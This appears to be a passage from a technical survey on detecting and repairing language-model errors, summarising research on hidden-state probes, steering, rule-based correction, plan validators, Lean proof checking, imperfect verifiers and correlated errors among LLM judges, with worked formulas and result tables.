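To train a probe for errors, researchers run the model on many problems with known answers and leave the model itself unchanged. For each problem, they save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, such as the last piece of text before the answer, and label it as an error or a non-error. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

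*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *c*

Training adjusts the weights and the constant *c* until errors tend to get high scores and non-errors low ones. The researchers then test the probe on problems left out of training. A linear probe can do little more than combine what the network has already computed, whereas a more complex classifier might compute the answer from the question.

Most studies measure a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen non-error. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC describes only how well the probe ranks cases, so someone still has to decide how high a score should trigger a correction.

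A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. The later layers compute the answer from particular combinations of the numbers in the hidden state, and the probe may use other combinations. The output can contain much less information about the right answer than the hidden state it comes from, though it cannot contain more. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information in the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

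### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. From 500 problems they made 1,400 partly worked solutions, or traces. In 500 traces, all the steps were right. In the other 900, the researchers made one step wrong, for instance by adding one to the result or confusing hours with minutes, and carried the wrong value forward. They tested five variants of four small open models, running one model both with and without long reasoning.

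In every variant, a linear probe separated traces with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. A probe trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth still had an AUROC above 0.91. Errors were much harder to detect from the models' output. Uncertainty measures based on word probabilities had an AUROC of at most 0.69, and the models hardly ever expressed doubt.

Yet the same probe was almost useless for predicting whether a planted error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The probe gives a high score whenever the error is present, whether or not the model recovers from it.

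This result is narrow because Goel and colleagues had trained the probe only to detect planted errors. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might have done better. Even with no planted error, the models got only 23% to 31% of final answers right without long reasoning, so most wrong answers had some other cause. The detection may also rely partly on superficial features of the text. In one model, a probe reached about 0.91 from an average of the numbers that represent the text before the first layer processes it, which depends only on which words and digits appear.

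The researchers then used the probe to trigger three kinds of repair. In the first, they prompted the model again with an instruction to recheck. In the second, the model regenerated the previous step and continued from the new version. In the third, they sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B on 65 traces, all with a planted error.

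| Repair | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the earlier step | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Sample four continuations and pick one | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Regeneration did slightly better, but a difference between 21 and 16 could easily be due to chance. Sampling rescued far fewer answers and broke hardly any. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rescued four and broke none, which would happen one time in 16 if rescues and breaks were equally likely. Sampling also required roughly ten times as much computation. Since every trace contained an error, these figures don't measure how often the repairs would spoil a correct trace, although the probe should seldom trigger repairs on correct traces.

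Regeneration seems to have removed many of the planted errors. The probe flagged 96% to 100% of the traces with errors before regeneration, but only 32% to 39% of them afterwards. Accuracy did not rise by as much, so regeneration was much more effective at preventing flags than at producing correct answers.

The results also varied with the kind of error. Regeneration rescued seven answers and broke one when the units were wrong, but rescued two and broke four when a step had confused a percentage with its remainder, such as 30% with 70%. Matching the repair to the error might therefore work better, but there were only 9 to 16 traces of each kind, and a corrector would first need a way to identify the kind of error.

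### Right answers behind wrong outputs

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied mistakes that a model made itself, rather than planted errors, when adding three-digit numbers. They recorded the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at the equals sign just before its answer, and chose the problems so that about half of the answers were wrong. In the last layers, several kinds of probe could read the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. Even if all of a probe's mistakes were on problems the model got wrong, the probe would still have read the right digit on about 80% of those problems.

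Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes could read the two numbers being added as early as layer 5, but could read the sum accurately only much later, which suggests that the network does much of the computation. Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into the right output than reading a clean copy of the right answer.

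They also trained a detector to predict the model's errors and applied it to steps in school maths problems. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. They then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, using five different wordings. The model corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). Four of the wordings left all 22 right steps unchanged, and the fifth spoiled one. The prompts didn't include the digit that a probe could read, only a warning that something was wrong, much like the requests to recheck that had worked poorly elsewhere.

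### How much of the knowledge is hidden

In September 2026, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argued in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. They asked models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, answered yes every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures left out of the probe's training.

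When the model must choose between yes and no, it picks the one with the higher score. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". The difference was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered yes every time. The scores were shifted toward yes but could still help separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. Raising the threshold for a yes from zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy to 81.0%, without access to the hidden states.

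| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | AUROC of the yes–no difference | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The threshold made no useful difference to the 4B model, which was already well calibrated. The 8B model gave 113 replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no", a problem avoided by reading its scores directly.

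Four worked examples in the prompt helped the smallest model about as much as the new threshold did, and apparently in the same way. The examples moved the average yes–no difference almost exactly to zero but left the conclusions' ranking by that difference largely unchanged.

The probe's advantage over the model's own scores shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest, but even a small advantage can be useful. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 52 of these, a fix rate of 63.4%. The probe was right on 95.0% of all the questions, so using its verdicts instead of the model's would also spoil about 30 of the 1,118 right answers, a break rate of 2.7%. The fix rate is about 24 times the break rate, well above the ratio of 13.6 needed to break even, and accuracy would rise by 1.8 percentage points.

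This correction works because there are only two possible answers. If the probe detects that "yes" is wrong, the right answer must be "no". Detecting an error in an arithmetic problem or a computer program leaves nearly all of the repair to do.

Villuri and colleagues also found cases that a new threshold wouldn't fix. In one, the smallest model had to judge where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The probe reached 0.704 and the yes–no difference only 0.587, so more of the information failed to reach the output. On longer paths, neither was much better than chance. They cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found a 40% relative gap on factual questions between scoring answers from hidden states and scoring them from output probabilities. Their own tests used artificial problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much hidden knowledge remains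 in larger models or more natural tasks.

### What else a probe may be picking up

A probe trained to predict wrong answers may learn only to recognise hard questions. It would still help decide which questions to send to a person, but it wouldn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether hidden states predict errors in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, before the model had stated an answer. It predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the hidden states alone reached 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 reached by combining token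 probabilities with facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier given the same 48 pieces of text reached 75%, so the useful information was also available in the text. On school maths, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

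The probe was no better than simple features at choosing among sampled answers. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and looked at the 39 questions that had both right and wrong answers. The probe picked a right answer for 34 of them, where random choice would have averaged 23. A selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, picked a right one for 35. Much of the task was avoiding answers that the model had not finished.

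A probe might also use prompt length as a shortcut. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model would pass each of 444 programming tasks. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and reached an AUROC of 0.881. Predictions from prompt length alone reached 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains little of its success.

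Difficulty might explain much more, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for this. A hidden state recorded before the model starts writing is the same for every attempt at that prompt, so it can't show which attempts will fail. The experiment also tested repair, but without using the probe. The model failed 266 tasks at first and repaired only 20 of them, though it could retry each one up to four times with its old code and the error messages.

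Solution length was a much stronger baseline when the aim was to find the step at which a solution went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 4B and 8B. They restarted each solution from many points, sampled several continuations from each, and looked for the step after which no restart point led to success in more than 10% of its continuations. This step was typically 70% to 75% of the way through the solution. No individual probe located it more accurately than always choosing the point a fixed fraction of the way through.

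An average of five probes beat the length rule in one of two versions, so the probes may have picked up something besides length. The labels were also noisy, because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point. With better labels, the probes might prove more useful than this test suggests.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict wrong final answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text. At the 8B size, the probe predicted a better than even chance of success for 81% of the solutions that one step had made unrecoverable, and for 47% of the wrong solutions that had remained recoverable to the end. Starting again can sometimes fix both kinds of failure, but a corrector that used this probe to decide when to do so would miss more than half of them.

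Probes can also fail on types of data they weren't trained on. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had models judge their own programs, then trained probes to predict whether those judgements were right. For Qwen3-Coder 30B, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.76 when the training and test programs were in the same language and 0.67 when they were in different languages. A probe trained on algorithm puzzles scored 0.70 on new puzzles but 0.48 on practical programming tasks, a drop that testing on puzzles alone would not have revealed.

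### Repair inside the network

A corrector can also change the hidden states directly. Steering adds a direction to them, as in the experiments that made a model's own text look like a user's or injected a concept. Feature removal takes away the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction representing an unwanted feature. If *v* is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new state is

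*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where *h* · *v* measures how much of the feature is present. Later layers can then no longer read the feature from that direction, though they may still find related information in others.

Steering a model towards hidden states that a probe associates with right answers has not worked well. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing the steering direction, including the probe's own weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. Steering changed the model's output, but none of the seven methods consistently raised its success rate. One method trained the direction by rewarding success, yet on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Kirin compares the probe to a fuel gauge, which shows how full the tank is but doesn't control it. These tests were small and covered one family of models, so other methods might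 still work.

Steering may work better when researchers have found something that influences the model's behaviour, as Tsui did with the model's record of whose text it was reading. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, investigated another influence, a tendency to favour recent words. In one task, the prompt assigned a word to each of two labels, for example "apple" to the first and then "banana" to the second, with long stretches of filler after each. The model then had to pick the first label's word from about 50 candidates, and it often picked a wrong one.

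When Qwen2.5 3B gave a wrong candidate, a probe on its final hidden state identified the right one 74% of the time in the best case, compared with about 2% by chance. In three harder conditions, the probe succeeded between 12% and 39% of the time. A single misplaced yes/no threshold can't explain these errors, because the model was choosing among many words.

When a model fails because the right word is too far back in the prompt, an obvious repair is to repeat the word nearer the question. Karim and colleagues restated the correct assignment every 128 pieces of text. On prompts with 1,024 pieces of filler, this raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. On longer prompts, the same repair raised a Llama model's accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%. The Llama model had a different fault. It had stopped answering with any of the candidate words.

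Knowing the cause therefore helped explain when this repair would work. But the repair changed the prompt rather than the network, and the experimenters had to supply the right answer, which a corrector that already had it could simply give. Karim and colleagues also designed tests with irrelevant and incorrect reminders but did not report the results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reminders' content.

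Campos and colleagues tested more directly whether knowing what controls a decision helps judge it. They looked for a small part of the hidden state that determines a model's verdict on a program. To find it, they copied part of the state from one program's run into another's, and adjusted which part they copied until the second run gave the first run's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only this part had an AUROC of 0.73 when the programming language changed, versus 0.67 for the ordinary probe.

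For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the method had no significant advantage. In some of its layers, the selected part controlled the decision, since copying it produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But a probe on the same part was barely better than chance at predicting whether a verdict was right, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58.

For one of these two models, knowing its reasons improved monitoring. Campos and colleagues did not use those reasons to repair the verdicts, and Karim and colleagues needed the answer to make their repair. These experiments don't show whether access to a model's reasons helps a corrector make better corrections.

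### Tools that describe internal activity in words

An ordinary probe detects only the property labelled in its training data. In December 2025, Anthropic presented "activation oracles", language models trained to answer natural-language questions about their own hidden states (activations).

A tool that accepts new questions could be more flexible, but its answers may be fluent but wrong, so developers would still have to check them against known internal states.

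Even unreliable answers may help in choosing which cases a person should examine, because a false alarm would take some of that person's time but wouldn't automatically replace a good decision with a bad one.

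## Checking answers against outside rules, plan validators and proof checkers

A checker can test whether a policy's output meets a requirement without looking at the policy's hidden states or stated reasons. How much this helps depends on the requirement. Checking against the rules of a planning problem can show for certain whether a plan works, and checking against the rules of logic can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions with the same certainty. Checking for a pattern that has often accompanied past errors guarantees nothing about the current case.

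### Rules learned from a classifier's mistakes

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, analyse "error detecting and correcting rules", which work on the output of a trained classifier. In their running example, a classifier gives each picture of a car several labels, such as "dodge" and "us". If it assigns "toyota" and "us", the labels conflict. A detecting rule removes "toyota" whenever "us" appears beside it, and a correcting rule can then put "dodge" in its place.

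People choose conditions that might indicate an error, such as a clash between labels or a disagreement with a second model. A program then learns from labelled data which of these conditions tend to accompany errors. The rules work without access to the classifier's internal numbers.

Let *P* be the label's precision, the share of "toyota" labels that are right. Let *q* be the share of those labels for which the condition holds, and *w* the share of labels that are wrong when it holds. Removing the flagged labels takes away *q*(1 − *w*) right ones and leaves 1 − *q* labels in all, so the new precision is

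*P*′ = (*P* − *q*(1 − *w*)) / (1 − *q*)

Subtracting *P* gives the change:

*P*′ − *P* = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (*w* − (1 − *P*))

Since 1 − *P* is the label's ordinary error rate, precision rises if and only if flagged labels are wrong more often than "toyota" labels in general. The proof doesn't assume that the condition and the errors are independent. The formula also shows that a rare condition can't change precision much, however reliable it is.

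Removing labels can only lower recall, the share of real Toyotas that get the label. If recall starts at *R*, it falls by *q*(1 − *w*)*R*/*P*.

Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 cars "toyota" and is right about 800 of them, and there are 1,000 real Toyotas. The condition holds for 100 of the labels, of which 70 are wrong. Removing all 100 leaves 770 correct labels out of 900, so precision rises from 80% to 85.6%. Recall falls from 80% to 77% because 30 real Toyotas lose their label.

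So far the rule has only detected errors. If it also relabels all 100 cars "dodge" and 40 of them are Dodges, it fixes 40 of the 200 errors and breaks 30 of the 800 right labels. The fix rate of 20% is 5.3 times the break rate of 3.75%, above the ratio of 4 needed to break even, so the number of right labels rises from 800 to 810. If only 20 are Dodges, the number falls from 800 to 790, even though the rule detects errors as well as before.

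Shakarian and colleagues prove a related limit on relabelling. If the cars relabelled "dodge" are Dodges no more often than the classifier's own "dodge" labels are right, relabelling cannot raise the precision of "dodge". Overall accuracy can still rise, however. If the classifier's own "dodge" labels are 90% right and relabelling adds 100 that are 40% right, "dodge" becomes less precise, but the example still gains ten right answers.

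They also explain why relabelling is hard. If a well-trained classifier cannot tell a group of cars apart, it already gives them the most probable label, so any other label would be wrong even more often. A correcting rule needs information that the classifier lacked or did not use. In earlier experiments, rules that combined several models' predictions made up for the recall lost in detection, but relabelling helped less on a task with five kinds of movement track.

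The rates *P* and *w* come from past data and may change when the data do. A clash between labels should still indicate an error on new data, but a condition that happened to accompany errors in the training set may not.

### Plans that a program can check step by step

A plan validator works from the description of a planning problem, which lists what each action requires and what it changes, so it needs no statistics about past errors. It follows a proposed plan one action at a time and rejects it if an action's requirements aren't met or the final state misses the goal. The validator is therefore sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that violates the stated requirements. It also accepts every valid plan, which soundness alone does not guarantee, so it never sends a correct plan back for a revision that could make it wrong.

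Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on four kinds of problem whose answers a short program can check. In Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, the solver must colour a set of points so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the solver must find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem, disguised by renaming its actions and properties.

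In one version of the test, GPT-4 judged each of its answers and tried again if it found a fault. In others, an outside program checked the answers and reported either only that an answer was wrong or also what the first error was. In the simplest version, GPT-4 got the original question again after each rejection, without its earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

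| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports "wrong" | Program names first error | Asked afresh, up to 15 answers | Asked afresh, up to 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. A checker that rejected every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4. In ordinary Blocksworld, where self-checking raised the score, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans.

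The outside program raised the score on every task. In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 40 to 87, which means it corrected about 78% of the wrong answers. But the program relied on GPT-4 to produce a right answer, and GPT-4 seldom did so in Mystery Blocksworld.

Asking GPT-4 afresh for up to 15 answers, with the program checking each one, kept about 60% of the best gain from feedback in Blocksworld and a larger share on the other tasks. Giving GPT-4 details of its error made a large difference only in Blocksworld. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, without the program, every score stayed within two points of the first answer's. Most of the gain therefore came from the program identifying correct answers when GPT-4 produced them.

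Somewhat newer models were much better at checking their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge and revise its plans for up to ten rounds. Its score on 600 Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when a majority vote of five self-checks decided each verdict. With a validator in place of the self-checks, it reached 91.5%.

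The instructions seem to explain much of the improvement. They defined every action and told the model to check each action's requirements and write down the resulting state, as a validator does. On a harder set of problems, they raised the score from 55.7% to 79.5%, while a general request to evaluate the plan carefully raised it only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

This is an exception to the poor results of self-correction on reasoning questions, but planning problems are unusually suitable. They state all their rules, so a model can test its plan by following the rules one by one, independently of how it came up with the plan. The model's ability also matters, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, so current models may need less instruction.

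An outside validator can help even a good model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 98.2% of harder Blocksworld problems within seven rounds with a validator. With a checker and up to 50 rounds, the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of a set of calendar problems for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% on its own for $2.70.

A validator's guarantee covers only the rules in the problem description. If the description omits the fact that one block is too heavy to lift, the validator will accept a plan that lifts it.

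### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers can guarantee that a proof is correct even when nobody has solved the problem before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof is dated October 18, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, is dated the next day. OpenAI published both on October 26 (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026).

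An ordinary mathematical proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. A Lean proof has to account for every step, though automated tools fill in many of them. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and what came before.

The kernel accepts any valid proof, even a lucky guess, and rejects any proof with a gap, regardless of how elegant it is, who or what wrote it, or how they thought of it. A model's poor access to its own reasons does no harm here, because nobody has to rely on its account of how it found the proof.

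Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat proof checkers as never accepting an incorrect proof. A rejection is less informative, because a failed proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, and the mathematical idea may be sound even if its Lean version has a gap. The model can try again, but Lean doesn't supply the missing step.

Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. So 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, not 2. Someone who writes a theorem with this kind of subtraction may prove something different from what they intended. A definition with contradictory requirements is worse. Nothing can satisfy it, so any claim about all the objects that satisfy it is automatically true, and Lean will accept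 a proof of that claim.

For local smoothing, a specialist has to read the formal statement and its definitions and confirm that they match the conjecture. Lean lets authors add axioms, but it can list the ones a proof uses, so reviewers should also check that list for extra axioms. These checks take far less work than checking the whole proof.

### When a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers

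Most tasks have no sound checker. Software tests cover a limited set of inputs, and developers often use one language model to judge another. Such checkers accept some wrong answers, and the risk of accepting one grows with each new attempt.

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of answering a given question correctly on each attempt. The checker accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *u*, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something. On each attempt, the chance of an accepted right answer is *pt*, and the chance of any accepted answer is *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of having submitted a right answer after *N* attempts is

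(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that the checker has accepted at least one answer, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. More attempts don't change the first factor, so the product of the two can't exceed it.

The table shows results for a model that is right on 10% of attempts and a checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The last column is for a sound checker that also accepts 95% of right answers.

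| Attempts allowed | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing accepted | Right answer, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% | 63.1% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

With a checker that catches 95% of wrong answers, the accepted answer is still wrong about a third of the time. On a harder question, where the model is right on only 1% of attempts, the ceiling on accuracy falls from 68% to 16%, because nearly all the answers reaching the checker are wrong.

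This is why it can be better to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues had models write up to 200 programs for each coding task and submit the first to pass the standard tests. They then checked for bugs with a much larger set of tests. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so later ones go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the standard tests is more likely to be wrong. With a weak model and a high penalty for errors, the best number could be zero.

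Tests catch a smaller share of the mistakes that better models make. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. But Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it.

Both findings can hold because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose every correct program passes. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For a stronger model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 3%.

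Imperfect checkers also reject correct answers. Iyengar examined an agent that repaired bugs in real software and got 32.5% of its repairs right. When a language model could veto repairs and the agent had no second attempt, the share fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected about 23% of the correct repairs and could not fix the wrong ones.

In mathematics, a program often checks only whether the final answer matches. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this automatic grading with grading by hand. The automatic scores were too high however many solutions the models produced, and false positives were more common on harder problems.

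### Models judging models

A second model is useful as a judge only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. Suppose two models each decide whether to accept a set of false claims. If they accept shares *e*₁ and *e*₂ of them, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and only the first term remains. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would then share an error on 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%.

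Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 open models on five sets of claims. They used probes to read most of the verdicts from the models' hidden states. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

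The formula helps explain this. In the example with two 20% error rates, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers the share to 6.8%. Someone choosing a judge may gain more from an accurate model than from an unrelated one.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked two models about each claim and its opposite separately, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

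In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also measured how much models' errors overlap, using 71 models and multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own will mark these shared errors as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

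Even a judge of quite different design may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no reasoning. When three ordinary language models judged the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

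Some of these errors may be disagreements about standards. Rao and Callison-Burch counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from human ratings, and the models were stricter than the human raters on most of the graded scales. This shared strictness would make the models' verdicts agree with each other even if none of them had misread the work.

Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, because voting amplifies whichever verdict most of the judges give. On hard science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers, and using nine verdicts raised the share of right answers submitted by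 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

There is also evidence that strong models can make quite different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors two models share, divided by all the errors either made, two independent judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. These judges may therefore have been close to independent, but that depends on how often each was wrong.

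A different model is usually still a better choice for checking an answer than the one that wrote it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept about 37% to 68% of its own.

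The models did this in a fresh session, so removing the earlier conversation is evidently not enough to make a model judge its own work neutrally. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) supports this. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Changing a model's context did not clearly change which errors it found.

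Agreement among several models can also be more reliable than one model's review of its own answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 produced several answers to each question, and either DeepSeek itself or a panel of other models chose among them. The panel did better on all seven tests.

### Good feedback that models do not use

Even a checker that is always right may depend on the policy to make the repair. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models correct their answers with near-ideal feedback. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model could then try again, for up to ten rounds. Right answers stayed as they were, so the break rate was zero.

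Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the models would have reached by using all the good feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% short on competition maths (AIME 2024) and 3% to 8% short on GPQA's science questions.

The science result is surprising because a solver that eliminated each rejected option would answer GPQA's usual four-option questions correctly by the fourth attempt. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options, even after feedback that these were wrong.

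Some of the feedback was faulty. To separate this from other causes, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini label why two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved certain questions. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the labels. Claude had failed to use clear and accurate feedback in 62.8% to 100% of these cases, depending on the task and version. The AIME percentages are based on very few problems, since the whole set has only 30.

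Llama 4 Maverick still did much better with detailed feedback. It reached 73.3% on AIME when given explanations of its mistakes, 26.7 percentage points more than when told only that its answers were wrong. In Stechly's experiments, detailed feedback helped GPT-4 much less outside Blocksworld. The experiments used different tasks and models, and also different kinds of feedback. A validator can identify the action that fails, while GPT-4.1 mini could use the correct answer, and often a full solution, to point the model towards a better approach.

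A simple outside rule raised accuracy, though not to the level that full use of the feedback would have reached. The researchers had the Llama 4 models produce 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already proved wrong, and picked one of the rest at random. The cause of the problem remains unknown. They found no sign that confidence, familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning explained it, and different models got stuck on different questions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use feedback better.

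## Learned controllers with a safety monitor and a backup

A language model can usually try again when its answer fails a check, but a learned policy driving a car may not have time to. If the policy proposes a dangerous action, something else has to supply a safe one immediately. In the Simplex architecture, a second, simpler controller does this. Engineers can prove that it is safe under stated conditions, which they usually can't do for the learned policy.

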